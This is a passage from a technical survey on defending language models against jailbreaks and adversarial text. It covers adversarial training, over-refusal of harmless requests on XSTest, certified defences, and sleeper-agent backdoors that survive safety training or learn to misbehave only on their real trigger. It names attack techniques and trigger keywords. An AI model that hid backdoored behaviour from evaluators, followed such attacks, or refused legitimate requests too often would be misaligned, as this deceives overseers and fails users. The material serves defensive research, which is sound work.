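For the second term, Mazeika and colleagues use $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the harmful answer, and Xhonneux and colleagues use $\log p$. The slope of $-\log(1-p)$ with respect to $\log p$ is $p/(1-p)$, which is only about 0.001 when $p = 0.001$, so training nearly stops lowering $p$, whereas the slope of $\log p$ is 1 however small $p$ is. Xhonneux and colleagues got a considerably worse balance of robustness and usefulness with $-\log(1-p)$. Because $\log p$ can fall without limit, they added cut-offs to keep the model from over-optimising it. Hu and colleagues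 later found that removing the cut-offs improved robustness.

The third term is there because a model can satisfy the first two by refusing everything, which brings its attack success rate to zero but makes it useless. Any robustness figure for a chat model therefore needs an over-refusal figure alongside it, meaning the share of harmless requests the model refuses.

Standard tests of knowledge don't measure how often a model refuses requests. Xhonneux and colleagues note that researchers usually run MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, without the formatting used for conversations. ARC, a set of science questions, only compares the probabilities the model assigns to several given answers. A model could do well on both and still refuse most of what users ask it.

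### Training on prompts from an attack

In 2023, Jain and colleagues tried adversarial training on a fixed set of harmful prompts and saw little benefit. Making new prompts during training was too slow, because the suffix attack GCG needed about 20 minutes on a high-end GPU to produce one prompt against a model with 7 billion parameters.

Mazeika and colleagues' method, R2D2, reduces the computation needed for adversarial training by improving old prompts instead of starting again each time. It keeps a pool of 180 adversarial prompts. At each training step, it picks eight of them, updates them with five steps of GCG against the current model, and trains the model on the updated prompts. Every 50 steps it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied. The 500-step run took 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. Making eight new prompts for every step would have taken about 1,300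 GPU-hours.

HarmBench applied R2D2, an adversarial training method, to Mistral 7B, following the recipe for the chat model Zephyr. The GCG attack succeeded 5.9% of the time against the resulting model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B chat and 30.2% against Llama 2 13B chat. The R2D2 model was more robust than ordinary Zephyr under every attack in the benchmark, but the gain was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as the rewriting attack PAIR. Both Llama 2 models were still more robust than the R2D2 model on average across all the attacks.

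R2D2 seemed to reduce usefulness only slightly. On MT-Bench, which grades conversational answers out of 10, the R2D2 model scored 6.0 and Mistral 7B Instruct scored 6.5. Mistral 7B Instruct had different training, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of R2D2.

Xhonneux and colleagues got less favourable results when they re-tested the R2D2 model. It refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when they asked politely, and the same change of style got it to answer harmful requests. Nearly all the harmful requests in its training data were blunt commands, so the model had apparently learned to refuse that style of sentence. MMLU did not reveal the problem because of its format, and MT-Bench did not reveal it either, probably because its questions have a different style.

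### Perturbing embeddings

Instead of searching for adversarial text, Xhonneux and colleagues shifted the token embeddings, as FreeLB does for classifiers. Their method, CAT, takes ten gradient steps and limits each token's shift to 5–10% of the average embedding size, depending on the model. Over a full training run, R2D2 needed at least 299 times as many passes through the network as CAT.

They also tested a version called CAPO that doesn't need ordinary questions and answers to keep the model useful. It compares the model with its original copy, $p_0$, and minimises

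$$\left(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2, \qquad m = \log\frac{p_\theta(r\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(r\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(h\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(h\mid x)}$$

The margin $m$ measures how much training has favoured the refusal over the harmful answer. Once $m$ reaches the target $1/(2\beta)$, training stops pushing it higher. A smaller $\beta$ sets a higher target, which in the paper's tests made the model more robust but less useful, as expected.

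Training against shifts in embeddings protected models against attacks that use real text. On Zephyr, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time after CAT, compared with 40% after R2D2. CAPO reduced the success rate of all three main attacks to zero on Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. But PAIR still succeeded often on Phi-3-mini and Mistral 7B after CAT. The results come from only 40 harmful requests, so even when no attack succeeded, the true success rate could still be about 7%.

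A control experiment suggests that the embedding attacks were responsible for the gain in robustness. Training Gemma, a model with 2 billion parameters, on the same data with CAPO but without the attacks did not make it more robust. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and conclude that one can stand in for the other. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what one would expect from a correlation of this size with four data points, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

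Embedding-space training seems to have worked better on chat models than on BERT classifiers, where PGD sometimes gained only a point or two. This is possibly because these jailbreaks all push the model towards starting a harmful answer, which training can target directly, whereas a word-substitution attack can exploit many unrelated weaknesses in how a classifier processes a sentence.

### Perturbing internal activations

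Adversarial training can also perturb a model's activations, the vectors that pass from one layer to the next. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) do this in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. They perturb four layers spread evenly through the network, with a separate limit on the size of the perturbation at each layer. They expected activations to represent more abstract features than embeddings do, so training against these perturbations might affect the source of a behaviour and not just its usual triggers.

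The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. The middle column shows a control model trained on the same kind of refusals without attacks. The last column shows a model trained with shifts to both embeddings and activations. The attack rows give success rates, so lower is better.

| Test | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
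| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| MMLU accuracy | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Refusal training alone accounts for most of the gain against GCG, AutoPrompt and prefilling. If the only comparison had been with the original model, that gain would have seemed to come from the adversarial part of the training. PAIR, however, succeeded more often after refusal training, and less often only once the adversarial shifts were added. The experiment on Llama 3 doesn't separate the effect of shifting the activations from that of shifting the embeddings.

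The remaining attack success rates may be overestimates. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the answers their automatic judge marked as harmful were not. But they also attacked the model by hand and still found prompts that worked.

On Llama 2, the method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure with over 700 times fewer passes through the network. It used about 36 times less GPU time, which is still a large saving, but the number of passes clearly overstates the practical difference.

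*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) introduces ReFAT, a method that estimates which feature of a model's activations separates harmful requests from harmless ones. ReFAT removes that feature during training, so the model has to learn to refuse without it.

### Model size and computing budgets

All of these experiments use models with at most 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, in its 2025 version, examines whether size itself makes a difference. It covers Pythia models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, all trained on the same data, and models from the newer Qwen2.5 family. Its adversarial training experiments turn these models into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam, so the results apply to chat models only by analogy.

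Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model on IMDB and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and robustness within families of chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

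In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 new adversarial examples to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of adversarial examples and clean texts. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computation that they needed more in total.

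The attacker can spend more too. Let $D$ be the computation spent on adversarial training and $A$ the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. For a model of fixed size, the results roughly follow

$$A = k\,D^{s}, \qquad s < 1$$

For every model in the study, when the defender doubles $D$, the attacker has to multiply $A$ by only $2^s$, which is less than two. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, the defender would have to quadruple $D$ to make the attacker double $A$.

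However, $k$ grew with model size, so attacking a larger model took more compute for the same amount of defence compute. If this trend continues, a large enough model could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend, though this extrapolates from one kind of attack and one kind of training. The paper notes that GCG is an inefficient way to produce training examples and that embedding-space methods might improve the defender's position.

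Larger models were also more robust to some changes in the attack. The training examples had the adversarial string at the end of the text. When the researchers placed it slightly earlier, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they placed it at the beginning, no model was reliably robust, whatever its size. Jia and Liang's reading-comprehension model had a similar weakness in 2017.

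*Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, Zajac and colleagues, July 2024) reported that training on random strings made models with more than 100 million parameters much more robust to GCG, a stronger attack. The 2025 version instead reports that small models benefit more from this training than large ones, and even against small models, GCG's success rate falls only from above 95% to below 75%. Training on GCG did protect models of all sizes against BEAST, a weaker attack. This suggests using the strongest practical attack for training.

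### Covering more of what people might write

Hu and colleagues trace the failures of adversarially trained chat models on translated and past-tense requests to two separate sources of error. Let $W(\theta, x, y)$ be the worst-case loss from the min-max objective, with $y$ now a harmful answer and $x$ a prompt that might lead to it. Developers would like to minimise the average over all such pairs, but they can only use the average over the $n$ pairs in their dataset:

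$$R_{\text{pop}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\,[W(\theta,x,y)], \qquad R_{\text{emp}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W(\theta,x_i,y_i)$$

A better attack brings the computed $W$ closer to the true worst case around each prompt, but it doesn't help with prompts far from any in the dataset. A request in the past tense is ordinary language, so it may work against every model, whereas a GCG suffix usually exploits the quirks of one model.

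Hu and colleagues' method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), fills in the missing prompts with a diffusion language model. An ordinary chat model learns which answers follow from a prompt, but a diffusion model learns prompts and answers jointly, so it can also start from an answer and sample prompts that might have produced it. They took 100 harmful behaviours from HarmBench's training data, sampled 1,000 prompts for each, and kept the 16 most effective for each behaviour. They then ran CAT on the 1,600 prompts, with a penalty for changing the model's answers to ordinary questions.

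They also prove a bound. If the loss never exceeds $M$ in size and the diffusion model's prompts differ from real ones by at most $\varepsilon$ on average, measured by total variation distance, then

$$|R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{diff}}| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

where $R_{\text{diff}}$ is the average loss on the diffusion model's prompts. With $M = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, for example, the two averages differ by at most 1. Nobody knows $\varepsilon$ for real harmful prompts, though. The bound also applies to prompts straight from the diffusion model, while DAT keeps only 16 in every 1,000, so it supports the general idea more than the exact method.

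The table shows results on 100 harmful requests from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. MixAT trains on both text attacks and embedding shifts. The BoN attack relies on random edits, and Inpainting uses a diffusion model to produce prompts. "Any attack" is the share of requests for which at least one attack worked, counting a direct request as an attack. XSTest consists of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and its column shows how many the model answered.

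| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | BoN | Direct request | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B: original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3 8B: CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3 8B: activation shifts | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3 8B: MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
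| Llama 3 8B: DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B: original | 92% | 45% | 98% | 27% | 99% | 100% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B: CAT | 9% | 14% | 11% | 0% | 92% | 93% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B: MixAT | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B: DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 14% | 18% | 46.4% |

DAT more than halves the share of requests that at least one attack can break, compared with the next best method. Hu and colleagues tuned the training settings on CAT and reused them for DAT, which should, if anything, favour CAT.

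However, nearly all of DAT's lead comes from Inpainting, which uses the same kind of generator that produced DAT's training prompts. The other methods had not seen this kind of attack in training. Without Inpainting, the lead disappears. On Llama 3, DAT's other four columns add up to 18, so those attacks together broke at most 18 of the 100 requests. For MixAT, the limit is 10. On Qwen2.5, the limits are 8 for DAT and 7 for MixAT, too close to separate the methods.

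The main comparison also leaves out translated and past-tense requests, although models' failures on such requests motivate the method. DAT may well help with them, since the diffusion model generates fairly natural and varied prompts. Testing DAT on these requests would provide much stronger evidence than another result on Inpainting.

Other experiments support parts of the explanation. Training on the diffusion prompts without embedding shifts cut Inpainting's success rate on Llama 3 to 23%, but BoN still succeeded 88% of the time, so varied prompts don't replace the search for a worst case around each one. In a separate series of models, training on 16 prompts per behaviour instead of one lowered Inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%. Inpainting succeeded 22% of the time against models trained on the 16 most effective prompts, compared with 61% against models trained on the 16 least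 effective.

### How robust these models were by 2026

Hu and colleagues' February 2026 results also provide a new test of the earlier methods. The models trained with CAT and activation shifts still do well against GCG, BoN and direct requests, which succeed at most 11% of the time. PAIR succeeds 13–15% of the time. Inpainting, which neither model was trained against, succeeds on around nine requests in ten for both models. Most of the text classifiers showed the same pattern.

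Adversarial training increases over-refusal more than earlier tests suggested. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that their Llama 3 model answered 99.8% of harmless requests. On XSTest, where harmless requests are harder to tell apart from harmful ones, a Llama 3 model trained with their method answered 44.4%, down from 66.0% for the original. These rates don't show how often the model would refuse ordinary requests. But DAT also lowered Qwen2.5's rate on XSTest from 74.8% to 46.4%, which would annoy users with legitimate questions about sensitive subjects. The same model's MMLU accuracy fell by only 1.6 points.

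Developers can adjust the balance between robustness and compliance by changing the strength of the penalty and the number of attack steps. When Hu and colleagues varied both, DAT resisted Inpainting better than CAT and MixAT at every level of compliance on XSTest. With compliance close to the original Llama 3 model's, DAT was not very robust to Inpainting, about the same as the earlier methods.

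Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, sort 34 published jailbreak methods into seven types and conclude that work on defences lags far behind work on attacks. That conclusion rests partly on a count of papers, and many attacks could still share the same few weaknesses. The tests in this section cover little of the field. For example, five of the 34 methods spread an attack over several messages, while the evaluations of R2D2, CAT, activation shifts and DAT described here concentrate on single prompts.

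Niloy and Rahaman tested no adversarially trained models, but their results also suggest that ordinary safety training is weakest against reworded requests. Their language-model judge rated 7.7% of answers to direct requests as at least partly harmful, compared with 53.4% when the prompt presented the request as hypothetical and 62.3% when it disguised the wording. The doubts about the judge apply to all three figures, but its error rate would have to differ greatly between categories to explain such a gap.

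Xhonneux and colleagues cite work in which adaptive attacks reached success rates of nearly 100% on widely used chat models, so results under standard attacks probably overstate robustness.

The chat models in these adversarial training experiments have at most 14 billion parameters. Companies also use separate classifiers to screen their models' inputs and outputs. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often a jailbreak would work against a large commercial system.

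### Planted behaviours that survive training

Adversarial training can only correct failures that the search for adversarial prompts finds. Someone who plants a backdoor deliberately makes the failure hard to find by training the model to behave normally until its input contains a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues built such models, including one designed to behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024, and then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training.

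The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the planted behaviour could survive training on good examples, training on human feedback, and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in evaluations but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

One might expect this if the search finds only false triggers. Training then penalises the bad behaviour on those inputs but not on the real trigger, so the model can lower its loss by becoming more selective about when it misbehaves. A falling attack success rate would then be misleading, because the search would be running out of false triggers while the real one still worked.

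Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether shifting a model's internal activations during training helps remove harmful behaviour planted behind a trigger. Such a shift might set off the behaviour even if nobody knows the trigger. They took five models in which other researchers had planted keyword triggers and trained them to prefer harmless answers, with and without the shifts. A separate model scored the answers to prompts containing the trigger, giving safer answers higher scores.

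Ordinary training did little, and for one trigger it made the backdoor stronger. With the shifts, safety scores rose sharply for all five triggers. The score for "SpyL4bb" rose from −6.95 at the start to −1.27 after ordinary training and 2.78 with the shifts. "ILoveAppleJuice" had the lowest final score, going from −4.59 at the start to −4.34 after ordinary training and 0.00 with the shifts. MMLU accuracy was less than one point lower with the shifts than after ordinary training.

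Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the sleeper-agent problem, but they did not test it on Hubinger and colleagues' models. They used a keyword as the trigger, which is simpler than a belief about the date. The developers also knew roughly what kind of bad behaviour to look for, which they might not know with a real hidden behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested whether training removes a capability or only suppresses it. They trained models to unlearn hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking, then retrained them repeatedly on two examples of the unlearned material. Retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model's score when the unlearning had not used activation shifts, and 59.9% when it had, so most of the unlearned knowledge was still easy to recover even with the shifts.

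## Alternatives that come with a mathematical guarantee

A model that resists every known attack may still fail against the next one, as chat models trained with CAT did against Inpainting. A certified defence provides a proof that, for a given input, no change within a defined set can alter the model's answer. The proof holds for every attack that stays within the set, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

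A certificate guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same under changes in the set. The answer may still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. This is a lower limit on the model's true robustness, because a proof can fail even when no allowed change would alter the answer. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit. If the two figures are close, they give a close estimate of the model's robustness to that set of changes.

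### Interval bound propagation

The certified training that Jia and colleagues compared with random augmentation uses interval bound propagation, which others had developed for image models. For each word, the method finds the smallest axis-aligned box that contains the embeddings of the word and its allowed substitutes. It then computes upper and lower bounds on each value inside the network when each word's embedding can lie anywhere in its box.

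Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates and the fisherman review may contain any of three words. The last column shows the output of one unit in a linear layer.

| Word | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $2x_1 - 3x_2 + 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| touching | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| poignant | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| affecting | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The box runs from 0.8 to 1.2 in the first coordinate and from 0.5 to 0.9 in the second. For a unit with weights $a$ and bias $b$, and inputs between $\ell$ and $u$, the output lies between $\mu - r$ and $\mu + r$, where

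$$\mu = a\cdot\frac{\ell+u}{2} + b, \qquad r = |a|\cdot\frac{u-\ell}{2}$$

The centre of the box is (1.0, 0.7), so $\mu = 2 - 2.1 + 0.5 = 0.4$. The box extends 0.2 from its centre in each direction, so $r = 2\times0.2 + 3\times0.2 = 1$. The output is therefore between −0.6 and 1.4. The next step is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its output never falls when its input rises, so applying it to both ends gives the new bounds, 0 and 1.4.

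These bounds become the input to the next layer, and so on to the end of the network. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for any other label, no combination of substitutes can change the answer. One pass through the network with intervals in place of numbers therefore covers all $10^{31}$ versions of a typical review.

The bounds are usually wider than necessary. None of the three words gives a value above 1.1, but the upper bound is 1.4 because of a corner of the box where no word lies. Later layers widen the bounds further because the method ignores how quantities depend on each other. If a later unit subtracts a number $h$ from itself, and $h$ is between 0 and 1.4, the result is always zero, but the method computes bounds of −1.4 and 1.4. After many layers, the bounds can be too wide to prove anything.

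Jia and colleagues deal with this by training the network to have tight bounds. If $L$ is the ordinary loss and $\bar L$ the computed upper limit on the worst-case loss, training minimises

$$(1-\kappa)\,L + \kappa\,\bar L$$

where $\kappa$ sets the weight on robustness. The boxes start small and grow to full size during training. Using full-size boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy by five points. The network also learns to transform the embeddings before it draws the boxes, so that groups of synonyms fit into them more closely. Without this step, no network of the main type got above 52.2% certified accuracy on held-out reviews.

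### Results on film reviews

Jia and colleagues tested three small networks on IMDB. The bag-of-words model averages word embeddings and ignores word order, the convolutional network (CNN) uses short runs of neighbouring words, and the LSTM processes the review word by word. The table shows accuracy under the genetic attack, followed by certified accuracy.

| Training | Bag of words | CNN | LSTM |
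|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.6% / 0.8% | 7.9% / 0.1% | 6.9% / 0.0% |
| Data augmentation | 34.6% / 3.5% | 35.2% / 0.3% | 33.0% / 0.0% |
| Certified training | 70.5% / 68.9% | 75.0% / 74.2% | 64.7% / 63.0% |

The CNN's true robustness after certified training is between 74.2% and 75.0%, so a better attack could lower the measured figure by less than a point. After augmentation, it could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. The near-zero figures in the first two rows come from very loose bounds, so they don't prove that these networks are that fragile. They do show that interval bounds are of little use for checking a model trained in the ordinary way.

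Training for the guarantee lowered the CNN's clean accuracy on IMDB by eight points and the bag-of-words model's on SNLI by four, from 83% to 79%. Each pass over the training data took two to four times as long as usual. However, computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took more than three hours.

The attacks that still worked were mostly on reviews that were difficult for the model even before the attack. The model had been more than 70% confident of the correct label in only 14% of these reviews, compared with 92% for the ordinarily trained network.

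Jia and colleagues measured the 40-point lead against augmentation and did not test adversarial training. The closest comparison is probably Bouri and Saoud's input-space method, which came within three points of the CNN's accuracy under attack on IMDB and lost less clean accuracy. Bouri and Saoud used a different attack, so the figures don't show which method is better. Good adversarial training on small networks could still provide most of the same robustness with a smaller loss of accuracy, but without the proof.

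The method has had less success on larger models. Jia and colleagues suspect that the LSTM did worst because the method's bounds get looser over the LSTM's long chain of computations, and BERT has a long chain too. BERT is a transformer, and Li and colleagues list a 2020 version of the method for transformers, but later work on certificates for BERT-sized models has mostly used other methods.

### Voting over random synonyms

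Randomized smoothing makes many randomly altered copies of a text, classifies each one, and returns the label with the most votes. It needs no access to the network's internals. If an attacker's changes can affect only a limited share of the copies, they can change only that share of the votes.

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, replace every word in each copy with a random choice from a pool of up to 100 related words. Suppose the attacker swaps a word for a synonym and the pools of the two words overlap by a share $q$. A random replacement for the new word could then have come from the old word's pool with probability $q$. If the attacker swaps $R$ words with overlaps $q_1, \dots, q_R$, the vote share of any label changes by at most

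$$Q = 1 - q_1 q_2 \cdots q_R$$

In the worst case, the leading label loses $Q$ and the runner-up gains $Q$, so the answer is safe if the lead is more than $2Q$. For example, three swaps with overlaps of 0.9 give $Q = 1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$, so the lead has to exceed 0.542. A vote of 80% to 20% is enough, since its lead is 0.6. A fourth such swap raises the required lead to 0.688, and the same vote is no longer enough.

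The proof often succeeds on a 200-word review even when the attacker may change every word, although that rate suggests it would fail. It succeeds because many overlaps are exactly 1. If a chain of synonyms connects no more than 100 words, they all share one pool, so swapping one for another doesn't affect the random copies. The attacker can't change words that have no synonyms.

With BERT, SAFER reached 87.35% certified accuracy on IMDB. In the same paper, ordinary BERT had 91% accuracy on clean text and 20.1% under TextFooler. Ye and colleagues also compared SAFER with Jia and colleagues' method on a CNN, using the same synonyms for both. SAFER's certified accuracy was 81.2% on IMDB, compared with 79.7% for the other method, and 24.9% on Amazon reviews, compared with 14.0%. The Amazon result offers little protection, so the IMDB results are not typical of all review data.

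The results depend heavily on the size of the pool. With 20 words per pool, the CNN had 88.5% clean accuracy but only 65.6% certified accuracy, because the pools overlapped too little. With 1,000 words per pool, clean accuracy fell to 67.5%, close to the certified accuracy of 65.1%, because the random replacements had destroyed much of the text's meaning.

SAFER and interval bounds both depend on lists of synonyms fixed in advance, and the guarantee doesn't hold if the attacker uses a word that isn't on them. Ye and colleagues suggest adding an "unknown word" entry to every list, but they consider this a naive fix.

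### Voting over masked copies

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, don't restrict the attacker to a list of allowed replacements. The attacker may replace a word with anything, including a misspelling or an unrelated word. Their method, RanMASK, hides most of the words in each copy of the text at random, so a replaced word can't mislead the model in the copies where it is hidden.

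The basic certificate follows from counting. Take a text of $h$ words, of which each copy keeps $k$, and an attacker who changes $d$ words. A copy is unaffected if it keeps none of the changed words, because it is then identical to a copy of the original text. The share of affected copies is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{h-d}{k}\Big/\binom{h}{k}$$

If the correct label's vote share on the original text is $p$, its share on the altered text is at least $p - \Delta$. The answer is safe as long as

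$$p - \Delta > \tfrac12$$

For a 44-word news item with 90% of its words hidden, each copy keeps four words.

| Words changed | Copies unaffected | Largest possible loss of votes ($\Delta$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 74.6% | 25.4% |
| 4 | 67.3% | 32.7% |
| 5 | 60.6% | 39.4% |
| 6 | 54.4% | 45.6% |
| 7 | 48.7% | 51.3% |

The defender estimates $p$ from a sample because there are too many possible copies to try them all. Suppose 4,750 of 5,000 copies get the correct label. Then, with 95% confidence, $p$ is at least about 94.5%. If an attacker changes five words, the correct label still keeps at least 55.1% of the votes, a majority, but with six changes the guaranteed share falls to 48.9%. The certificate therefore covers any five changes. With 4,000 correct votes, it would cover three. Even a unanimous vote would cover only six, because with seven changes, more than half of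 the copies would contain at least one changed word.

Zeng and colleagues report that RanMASK certifies over half of AG News items against any five changed words and over half of SST-2 reviews against any two. They used RoBERTa as the classifier. Both figures look too high, for two reasons:

- Their formula multiplies $\Delta$ by the share of correct votes among copies that keep a changed word, which makes the test easier to pass. This is valid if the share refers to the words the attacker actually picks, but they estimate it by averaging over random words. An attacker would pick words like "touching", and copies that keep such words are more likely than average to get the correct label, so the attacker has more votes to take away.
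- The procedure they describe returns the first number of changes that fails the test instead of the last one that passes. At a masking rate of 40%, for example, they report a guarantee for one changed word. But that word would appear in about 60% of copies, and by their own formula the correct label could be sure of no more than 40% of the votes.

Masking more words gives larger certificates but lowers accuracy. Clean accuracy on AG News was 96.2% with 40% of words hidden and 91.1% with 90% hidden, so the four words left visible are usually enough to tell what a news item is about. Heavy masking did more harm on the film reviews in SST-2. Accuracy there fell to 81.4% with 80% of words hidden, and at 90% the classifier did no better than guessing, because most masked copies no longer contained the few words that carry the sentiment.

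RanMASK also needs much more computation than an ordinary classifier, which runs once per text. Zeng and colleagues classified 1,000 copies of each text to choose a label and another 5,000 to certify it. *RobustMask*, a December 2025 paper, applies RanMASK's idea to models that rank search results.

### Inserted words and paraphrases

An attacker can get around RanMASK's certificate by inserting a single word, because the proof covers only replacements. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, close this gap by deleting words at random instead of masking them. If each word disappears with probability $s$, all traces of $r$ edits disappear with probability $s^r$. With two labels, the answer is safe if

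$$p - (1 - s^r) \ge \tfrac12$$

which has the same form as before but now covers insertions, deletions and replacements. With $s = 0.9$ and a vote share of 94.5%, the certificate again covers five edits.

Huang and colleagues tested RoBERTa on five datasets. Two of them, LUN and SatNews, contain unreliable news, which a real attacker would have more reason to disguise than a film review.

| Dataset | Average length in words | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, CERT-ED | Median number of edits covered |
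|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam emails | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

Their retest of RanMASK on AG News also gave a median of two, not five, though they chose a setting with higher clean accuracy.

These certificates cover fewer changes than real attacks make. Li and colleagues let attackers change about 21 words in an IMDB review, ten times the median that CERT-ED covers. A paraphrase can change nearly every word and the word order, so none of these certificates covers it. Huang and colleagues treat attacks that reword whole sentences as a separate category.

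Smoothed classifiers also resist some attacks that are too large for their guarantees to cover. CERT-ED's accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB was 54.0%, compared with 8.0% for ordinary RoBERTa. Some of this gain may not be real, because random copies make it harder for an attacker to tell whether a change helped. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) found that random masking looked most robust when the model classified a single masked copy, and less robust as it averaged over more. Averaging should make a defence more stable, so the paper attributes most of the measured robustness to the randomness obstructing the attack. Huang and colleagues also counted any attack that hadn't finished after ten minutes as a failure.

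On short texts, a larger certificate isn't always better, because a single edit, such as inserting "not", can reverse the meaning of a review. If a certificate covers any two edits, the classifier must keep its answer even when those edits turn praise into complaint. A certificate based on true synonyms avoids this problem but depends on the synonym list. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the problem for sentiment classification and expect it to be smaller in tasks such as detecting fake news, where the answer depends on the whole text.

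### Certificates for chat models

A chat model's answer has no fixed label, so most certificates in this area cover a simpler decision, such as whether a filter recognises a prompt as harmful. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) certifies this decision without voting. Against attacks that add a suffix, its method removes up to $d$ tokens from the end of the prompt, one at a time, and runs the filter on every shortened version. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. If an attacker appends at most $d$ tokens to a request that the filter would catch, one of the shortened versions is that request, so the attack fails. The paper shows that even the best possible guarantee from randomized smoothing would cover only much shorter suffixes.

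The method runs the filter up to $d+1$ times per prompt and causes more false alarms, since a harmless prompt has to pass every check. The guarantee covers only requests that the filter detects in their plain form. Someone who rewords the request instead of adding a suffix may get past the filter.

SmoothLLM works on the chat model itself. It changes random characters in $N$ copies of a prompt, runs the model on each, and goes with the majority. If each copy independently fails to jailbreak the model with probability $\alpha$, the whole defence holds with probability

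$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out. With ten copies, this is 99.4% if $\alpha$ is 0.8 but only 37% if $\alpha$ is 0.4, so everything depends on $\alpha$. To calculate it, the proof assumes that an adversarial suffix stops working once at least $k$ of its characters change. That is an assumption about the attack, and an attacker is free to look for suffixes that violate it.

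*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that the assumption rarely holds. As its experiments altered more characters, the success rates of GCG and PAIR fell gradually instead of dropping to zero. The paper proposes a weaker assumption, that the attack fails with at least a certain probability, and fits this to measured success rates. The resulting guarantee is more believable, but it applies only to attacks that behave like the measured ones, a dependence that certificates are supposed to remove.

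Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the largest recent claim in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. They train Llama 3 8B on prompts with some tokens hidden, then take a vote over 100,000 such copies. The full set of tests took about 450 GPU-hours. They report 73.5% certified accuracy against any five changed tokens when each copy keeps 70% of the tokens. This can't be right, because a single changed token appears in 70% of the copies and so decides the vote in the worst case. For one changed token, the last step of their proof requires a lead of more than 1.4, but a lead can't exceed 1. The theorem they state has a weaker condition that doesn't follow from the proof.

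In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) report much smaller certificates. They smooth a detector of harmful prompts by replacing tokens at random, and calculate the lowest vote share that any attack of a given size could produce. With GPT-4o as the detector, the certificates cover 2.02 changed tokens per prompt on average. With Llama 3 8B, the average is 6.41, but the attacker may change tokens only within a fixed region at the end of the prompt. Each certificate takes a million samples, which is far too many for a service that has to answer in seconds.

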